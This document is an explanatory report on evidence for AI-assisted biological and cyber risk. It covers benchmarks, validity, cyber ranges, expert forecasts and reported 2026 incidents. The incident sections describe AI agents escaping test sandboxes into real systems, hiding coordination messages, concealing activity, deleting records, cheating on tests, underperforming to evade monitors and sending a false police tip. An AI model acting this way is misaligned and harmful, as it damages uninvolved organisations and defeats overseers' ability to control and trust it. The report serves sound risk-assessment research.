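A few studies test the model's output in a real laboratory. In June 2025 SecureBio had OpenAI's o4-mini-high direct a robot through a DNA assembly, while a human assistant supplied the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs. Sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a larger effort with the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 improved what AI CERTs, a certification company, describes as a benign laboratory process. Such studies are better evidence of practical ability than any written answer, since the experiment either works or fails. But they measure what a model can do with the support of a professional laboratory, and they have no comparison group of people working without AI. Applying their results to dangerous work also requires assuming that the harmless procedure needs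 the same skills.

### Whether the questions measure the right skill

All of these tests raise the question of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides construct validity into parts, two of which apply here. A test has *content validity* if it covers the whole skill, not just the part that is easy to mark. It has *criterion validity* if its scores rise and fall with an outside measure of the same skill.

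The VCT's content is better than WMDP's because it concentrates on problems that come up in lab work. But no written test covers finding a laboratory, buying supplies without attracting attention or keeping a project going for months. The gap is wider for other hazards. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 public test questions that found none on self-replication or evading human oversight.

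Criterion validity is the bigger difficulty. The ideal measure would be success at making a weapon, but nobody can collect that data. The next best is how much a model helps people in a real laboratory, but the only large trial of this can't show how much laboratory success rises with test scores. The relationship may not be smooth either. In his essay for SecureBio, Götting notes that programming agents became widely useful quite suddenly once they were good enough, although their test scores had been rising steadily. He thinks it may be impossible to predict where such a jump would come in biology.

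Critics of the tests most often object that they don't measure tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg separate the part of it that people could put into words from "somatic" knowledge, which comes from physical practice. The VCT was designed to test some of the first kind, such as recognising from a photograph what has gone wrong. No written test can measure the second. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overrate its importance, since virologists who discuss the risk don't usually put it first. Donoughe says SecureBio's research suggests that scientists overestimate how hard it is to write their knowledge down. Robots may also replace some of the manual work, as in SecureBio's DNA experiment, but that was one assembly with a helper in the room, which is little evidence that a novice could do without manual skill.

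### Leaked answers and worn-out tests

Test makers keep some questions private so the answers don't leak into training data. They also mark their files with "canary strings", unique pieces of text that help developers filter the files out of training data or find out later that the files were included.

Tests also become less useful through *saturation*, when most models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over that period. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated.

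Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a given a, the information that a question provides about ability is proportional to P × (1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right. A question that the model gets right 98% of the time provides only about 8% as much.

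Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) applied item response theory to biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, but a set of hard ones still separated the models, and recent models had improved mainly on those. This is a reason for concern because researchers think the hard tasks matter most for real-world risk, though no one has yet measured whether they do.

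The usual response to saturation is to write harder questions. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on rare, specialised knowledge, with written answers that graders mark against a list of required and forbidden points. Experts score under 15%, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Donoughe sees a limit to this approach, because once a model knows more than the best available scientist, nobody can write a reliable answer key. Evaluators can instead ask models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, then run the experiments. But that doesn't work for judging a new theory or research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the idea was good.

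Developers have also shifted their attention to harder problems. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so its tests now focus on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. On one biological modelling task, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists but didn't consistently match the top tenth.

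### Why a low score can reassure more than a high score can alarm

Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have worked hard at *capability elicitation*, which means getting a model's best performance in a test. Extra training on biology can change a score substantially. Setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can also affect the result, as the NTI group points out, and testers don't always report which setting they used. An attacker with months may get more out of a model than a tester with a few days. SecureBio, for example, had one week with GPT-5.5. A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when researchers pushed it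 to evade their monitors.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a model could give a novice dangerous help. With thorough capability elicitation, 5% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would score low. A low score would then reduce the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 3%, while a high score would raise it only to about 50%. If careless testing made 50% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones score low, a low score would reduce the chance only to about 21%.

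A high score changes the estimate little in this example because 40% of the harmless models also get one. That is realistic, since a model can know the answers without being able to get a novice through weeks of laboratory work. As models improve, more of them will pass tests like these whether or not they are dangerous, so a pass will be even weaker evidence of danger. Low scores, which could help rule out danger, are also becoming rare, and on some tests no leading model gets one any more.

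### How thin is the evidence?

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could make a biological weapon with AI. The public question sets were mostly saturated, and nobody knew how closely they resembled real laboratory work. Companies said too little about their private tests for outsiders to judge them. No test properly covered the two obstacles that sceptics stress most, manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

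Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were largely justified. They did not infer that the models were safe, because the tests covered a fair part of the process, many people already have access to laboratories, and sceptics might be wrong about how much manual skill matters. The Active Site trial has since supported their caution about inferring uplift from test scores, but it was too small to remove the uncertainty that led them to accept the safeguards.

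An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), was more doubtful about the danger itself. It examined whether chatbots might help an attacker by supplying information and plans, and whether specialised biological tools might help design something harmful. Peppin and colleagues found four studies of chatbots. The first, in which groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, had no comparison with the ordinary internet. RAND and OpenAI did make that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving enough detail to judge it. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three later studies. Peppin and colleagues thought the specialised tools were still unreliable and needed expert users, expensive materials and data that is hard to get.

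They mainly recommended studying the whole chain from an intention to an attack. Information is an early part of that chain, and they found no study that connected it to the later parts. This criticism has held up well, and a high VCT score still doesn't establish that connection. Their conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk was less secure, because the studies behind it were too small to justify either reassurance or alarm. They did say that it would be irresponsible to dismiss future risk. Several of them worked for companies that develop AI models, which is a possible conflict of interest, as is SecureBio's defence of the tests it builds.

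Parts of the review are also out of date. It treated chatbots and biological tools as separate and assumed that only skilled people would use the tools. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested at RAND can begin to operate such tools themselves, so the two routes to harm are starting to merge.

Others at RAND read the early evidence quite differently. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples of models' answers that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. An example can show that a model gives a correct answer, but not that a user would have failed without it or would succeed with it. Brent and McKelvey also want better tests, built around the parts of a task that determine whether it succeeds, and Peppin and colleagues asked for something similar. The two sides disagree mostly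 about what to assume until those tests exist, and so about who should bear the burden of proof.

Götting, writing for SecureBio, replies that tests are the best evidence researchers can afford to collect again for every release. He compares them to experiments on cells in drug development, which are more informative than theory and much cheaper than a clinical trial. He considers saturation manageable because a test usually lasts for a few generations of models, and testers can run the old and new versions of a test side by side to keep a continuous record.

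Drug researchers can check their results in cells against a long record of clinical trials, and they know that many promising compounds fail in patients. Biology tests for AI have no such record. For now, they are most useful for comparing models and for noticing when a new one can do something its predecessors couldn't. It is reasonable to bet that they also predict real-world uplift, but researchers have barely begun to test this.

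### What a published score should come with

Readers can't judge a score without knowing how the testers got it. Ho and Berg give an example from the Claude Opus 4 system card, which set a danger threshold for a planning trial at five times the score of the group that had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would seem to be 125%. That might make sense if scores could go above 100%, but the card didn't give the range, even though publishing it would hardly have helped an attacker.

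McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard to prevent such gaps, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological question sets and asks a developer to report:

- which danger the test is relevant to, what result would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with a response
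- the number and type of questions, how graders marked them, and how the makers checked their quality
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers carried out capability elicitation
- average or best scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- who the human experts were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's, or why there was no human comparison
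- what the developer concluded, what result would have changed its mind, what it expects from models in the near future, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed

The request for a result that would have changed the developer's mind may be the most valuable. A company that names this result before testing can't change it afterwards without readers noticing. The item on disagreement is unusual because company reports normally present a single view. Where details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests as an example of what can happen when a company's safety evidence gets too little scrutiny.

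STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow every item and still have used a question set that has little to do with misuse. Fuller reports would at least let outsiders see when this has happened.

The NTI group sets out what each kind of study can support. A test of a model's abilities can't show that its safeguards work, and the model may still have a dangerous ability even if its safeguards pass their own test. Further evidence is needed to apply an uplift study's result to other people or tasks. Low performance helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and capability elicitation was adequate. None of these studies measures biological risk directly. The group adds that detailed reporting can reveal why two results differ, but can't establish that two tests measure the same thing.

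Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which rarely compare methods. They plan a shared reporting template and an exercise in which each member uses the same finding to decide whether a model should be released. If their decisions differ, the exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence, who the attacker would be or how much risk is acceptable. But the group may discuss only public information, so it can't examine the private tests that Ho and Berg found hardest to assess. It also won't certify models or advise on their release, and any guidance it produces will be voluntary.

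## What have closed test networks and real incidents shown?

Cyber tests come much closer to the hazard than biology tests, which nobody can check against the misuse they should predict. A tester can copy a company's network, seal the copy off and let a model attack it from start to finish. A break-in there harms nobody and takes many of the same steps as a real one. By December 2026, the strongest models could complete such an attack on a fairly well-secured copy every time they tried. AI agents also got into real systems that year without anyone telling them to, mostly during security tests, so some of the evidence is now direct.

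### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise. The tester hides secret information (the "flag") on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow tasks of this general kind at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in another round GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. It isn't clear which model was better, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores. A captured flag also doesn't always prove skill, because the model may have used a forbidden shortcut. The Decoder's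 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined had tried such shortcuts.

Developers run similar tests. Anthropic started in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 it added two tests of whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws. Finding such flaws is unusually good evidence because experts can confirm that a flaw is real without anyone using it to do harm. AISI had several models search a staging copy of its research platform for two weeks, and its staff then fixed several real problems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

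Even expert-level tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. To measure how models handle such attacks, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. The table gives AISI's results from May 2026 and from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

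| Range | What it simulates | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 attempts, and 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. The May results show that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish, but not that Mythos Preview was better. The Mythos Preview in the table was a later version than the one AISI had tested in April, so a result can go out of date without a new release.

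Zero Energy is the most informative of the three. AISI designed its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, and didn't plant a way into this one. The models found routes that AISI hadn't intended, so their success is harder to dismiss as solving a puzzle built to have an answer, as a sceptic could say of the earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though an error in the set-up had given it a head start. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its success rate on this network somewhere between 74% and 100%. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attempts were on the same one.

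AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised the estimated yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

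### What a closed network leaves out

The biggest omission from the test networks is opposition to the attacker. AISI says that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges it used in May also gave the attacker a foothold in the network from the start. Zero Energy has better security, but no security team was watching it. In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect the machines.

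A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each step independently has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that a defender acts on in time. A model that always succeeds on an unwatched network would succeed about 52% of the time. At 5% per step, it would succeed about 19% of the time. Nobody has published the real figure for an AI attacker, and it presumably varies a lot between companies.

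An attack on a closed network also has no real consequences. Completing Cooling Tower shows that a model can beat a simulated control system, but not how far a real blackout would spread, how soon engineers would restore power or whether hospital generators would start. Cyber tests are good evidence about break-ins, but they are hardly better than biology tests as evidence about the harm that follows.

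Other differences make defence easier in the tests than in reality. A real attacker can search thousands of organisations for a weak one and return to the internet for tools and information. However, AISI switches off the safeguards that developers put on their public models, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the results suggest. These questions remain unsettled, but Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

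### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were running with reduced safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit software to retrieve flags. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in these messages during the incident were among the unsolved 198.

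From 10 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this raised their scores. Most of them already had the right flag and kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it.

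Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. But agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. An OpenAI team had seen some of this activity in late May, and the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) also reports that some agents had tried to conceal what they were doing.

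The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The agents had also used accounts on four other services.

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) cited AISI's range results and wrote that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That is a fair conclusion for break-ins, because nobody had prepared Hugging Face's network as a test and it had the active defenders that the ranges lack. The defenders stopped the agents, but only after the agents had got a long way into the network. The incident is weaker evidence of what a criminal with a public model could do, because the agents had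 fewer safeguards, used an enormous amount of computing and pooled their work across separate test runs.

### What others found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online that ran on 15 real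 systems, and it used what it collected from one of them to get further into a security company.

The first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it was incomplete. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also said in the September report that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

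Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Transcripts are good evidence of what a model did, but the reasoning the model writes in them may be a poor guide to why it did it. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

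Researchers can safely rerun part of an incident, which would be very hard to do with a biological attack. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Like other proxy tasks, the rerun may not predict behaviour on the real internet.

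AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber range by seven models. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and found no resulting harm. It also said the margin had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

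Nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's, or 21% of the 43 it made. That is thousands of times Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500, but the two tests were set up very differently. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and in some runs faulty instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. Some agents also reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use.

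On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case, in which one of its models got into a real website during a test by Irregular, an outside company that had also run the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Intrusions have also happened outside security tests. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall describes an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public health spending. On 18 June it got into an Australian government health platform and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI learned of this in August and alerted the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had exposed no personal information.

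### Anthropic's October account

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server it should not have used, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

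One of them involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). This took no technical skill, and a test of hacking ability wouldn't have predicted it. Most of the tests described so far measure only capability, which is separate from whether a model stays within its instructions.

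The incidents have also changed the tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less like a real attack. Cyber testers now face a milder version of the biologists' problem, because they can no longer safely run the most realistic test.

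### What an intrusion can prove

These incidents show that AI agents can get into real organisations' systems without a human directing them, and can go unnoticed there for weeks. The intrusions also clearly depended on the AI, since no human attacker was involved who might have managed without it.

It remains unclear how likely a catastrophe is. No one has reported serious harm from any of the intrusions, but there have been too few to show that the risk is low. A record of 20 similar, independent intrusions without serious harm would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of serious harm of up to 14% in each one. The agents were also trying to finish a test or an errand. An attacker who wanted to cause a blackout would choose different targets and wouldn't stop after finding the flag, so the harm from these incidents may be a poor guide to the harm from deliberate misuse.

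The record is also incomplete, because it depends on what companies notice and choose to publish. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and OpenAI notified Australia months late. Fortune (2026) reported in September, after OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, that no American law required the company to disclose such events. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when it had arrived. Several of the known cases now appear in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund's lawsuit against the main American developers.

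### Anthropic's five biology cases

The closest thing to an incident record in biology is a report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. It describes five cases, between December and August, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported a biological weapon (summarised by Gounder, 2026, in *Anthropic report*). Two cases concerned making viruses more dangerous, specifically chikungunya and H5N1 bird flu. A third was a funding application for altering the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the other two involved toxins. Anthropic blocked the activity.

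The cases show that trained scientists asked for this kind of help and that some got past the controls on who may use Claude, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, pointed out that all the pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute may be protecting its troops. Researchers who hide their identity may have a weapons programme to conceal, or they may live in a country where Claude is unavailable and want the best tool for their work. To tell these apart, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

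Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have large research efforts with possible military uses and routinely evade its controls. It said they were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In a separate 30-day sweep, the company linked about 35 biological research efforts to what it called "adversarial state institutions", and most of those efforts were ordinary civilian science.

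It is hardest to establish whether Claude made any difference. These were working scientists, some with state funding, and they might have done the same research without Claude. A chat log records the model's answers but not whether an experiment later worked. In the chikungunya case, Claude refused a request and the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered. If it did, Claude's refusal may have achieved little. An answer from Claude would also have made little difference if a textbook would have served as well.

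## How do expert judgements and forecasts serve as evidence?

Researchers who want to know the chance that AI will contribute to a deadly epidemic or a crippling cyberattack next year have to ask people to estimate it. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps novices, and a chat log can show what somebody asked for, but neither gives that probability. Expert elicitation, the structured way of collecting such estimates, is good at showing where experts disagree and how much they think one change would matter. But nobody can check the probabilities they give, and similar estimates for nuclear reactors turned out to be less precise than stated.

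### From a question to a number

Organisers first choose the experts, and for AI risks the pool is small because panellists ideally understand both the models and the hazard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for a project of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, agreed to take part. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that biological panels include weapons specialists and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity researchers. People who chose to study a danger may be more inclined to take it seriously, and averaging their answers won't remove that bias.

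Next, the organisers split the risk into parts: how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow. Experts have evidence about some of these parts but little about the overall risk. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, however, a commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling the parts. SaferAI acknowledged in its reply that some experts had found the AI test they were shown irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate.

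Each expert then answers privately, so that a senior or confident colleague can't influence the others' answers. SaferAI's panellists gave four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, a facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the experts' estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes repeating these rounds until the estimates converge, and gives three to four months as the typical length of a three-round study. SaferAI used two rounds with an online workshop in between. Estimates may converge because the experts learned from one another's reasons or only because the outliers gave way, and the final numbers don't show which happened.

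Finally, the organisers combine the answers. The method they choose matters a lot when the probabilities are small. If five experts put an annual risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 1.3%.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who perform better on "seed questions", which are questions from the field being studied whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The method scores *calibration*, which is how well the true answers fit the stated probabilities, and *informativeness*, which is how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

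An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 seed questions should miss about two. Bad luck is a poor explanation for missing eight, because a well-calibrated person would miss that many only about four times in 10,000. An expert who missed eight would get little or no weight, however eminent. Someone who gave enormous ranges would miss very few but score badly on informativeness.

The method needs seed questions that resemble the real one. Climate scientists, who have plenty of measurements to draw on, have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Questions about AI-assisted attacks have very few known answers, but the Active Site laboratory trial supplied some. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did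 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to succeed without AI and 16% with it. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The true figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, although the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

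The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% for all 77, and 0.18% for the 15 who had predicted the trial best. Weighting people by accuracy, as Cooke proposes, would lower the estimate somewhat. But the ranking used 12 questions about a single trial, which is much weaker evidence of accuracy than 12 separate tests.

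### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when no commercial reactor had yet had an accident that killed members of the public. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. His team mapped the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each failure from operating records and engineers' judgement, and multiplied these probabilities together. They estimated that each reactor would have about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. They gave their probabilities for serious accidents an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

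In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. One difficulty was that a single cause, such as a fire, can disable both a pump and its backup. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, both fail about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

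The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979 and said that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident revived interest in the method, because the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, and both were involved in the accident. In 1990 the NRC completed a new assessment of five plants that used formal expert panels and treated uncertainty much more fully. Since 1995 its policy has been to supplement its engineering rules and safety margins with such estimates.

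AI researchers often cite nuclear power as a precedent, but their task is harder in at least one way. Pumps and valves fail often enough for operators to count the failures, and these parts don't change their behaviour to get round a safeguard, whereas an attacker might.

### The 2025 forecasts of AI and epidemics

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, describes it as the largest study ever of expert views on the subject. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Among them, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology,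 24% knew only biosecurity, and 17% knew only laboratory biology.

Respondents first gave a baseline estimate and then considered 13 abilities that AI might gain. The table shows the median expert's answers for two of them. Superforecasters gave similar answers across the abilities.

| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
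| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove about 90% of the added risk. They are protection against users who try to trick a model into helping, a requirement that developers keep leading models' weights private, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The estimate assumes that governments and companies adopt all of these, so it does not cover partial adoption.

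Survey respondents badly misjudged the timing. The median respondent expected AI to match the best virology team after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it. AI had probably also reached a second ability on the survey's list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

This doesn't mean that the annual risk has been 1.5% ever since. Somebody who expects an ability in the 2030s, but has to imagine it arriving by early 2026, may picture AI advancing faster in every respect and raise their risk estimate for that reason. Respondents may also have overestimated how hard the test was, and so assumed that any model able to pass it could do much more.

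The later survey by Parry and colleagues is a rough check. It took place after o3 had passed the mark, and its median was again 0.3%. The panels and the definition of the outbreak differed, but if forecasters believed that passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely, one would expect a higher figure. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 0.005% or less and a quarter saying 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

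After learning that the trial had found no clear uplift, 26 of the 65 respondents who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2%. They would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently think that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, which is reasonable, but then even a very good trial would settle only part of the argument.

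### How uncertainty travels through a chain

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks such an estimate into parts. It covers epidemics that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people could make a known virus without being stopped, then how many of them would try in a given year, and then the remaining steps. The ranges below should contain the true value 90% of the time.

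| Part of the estimate | Central value | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1% | 0.1% to 8% | 80 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| *Chance of an epidemic in a year* | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 70 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 |
| *Expected deaths per year* | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 240 |

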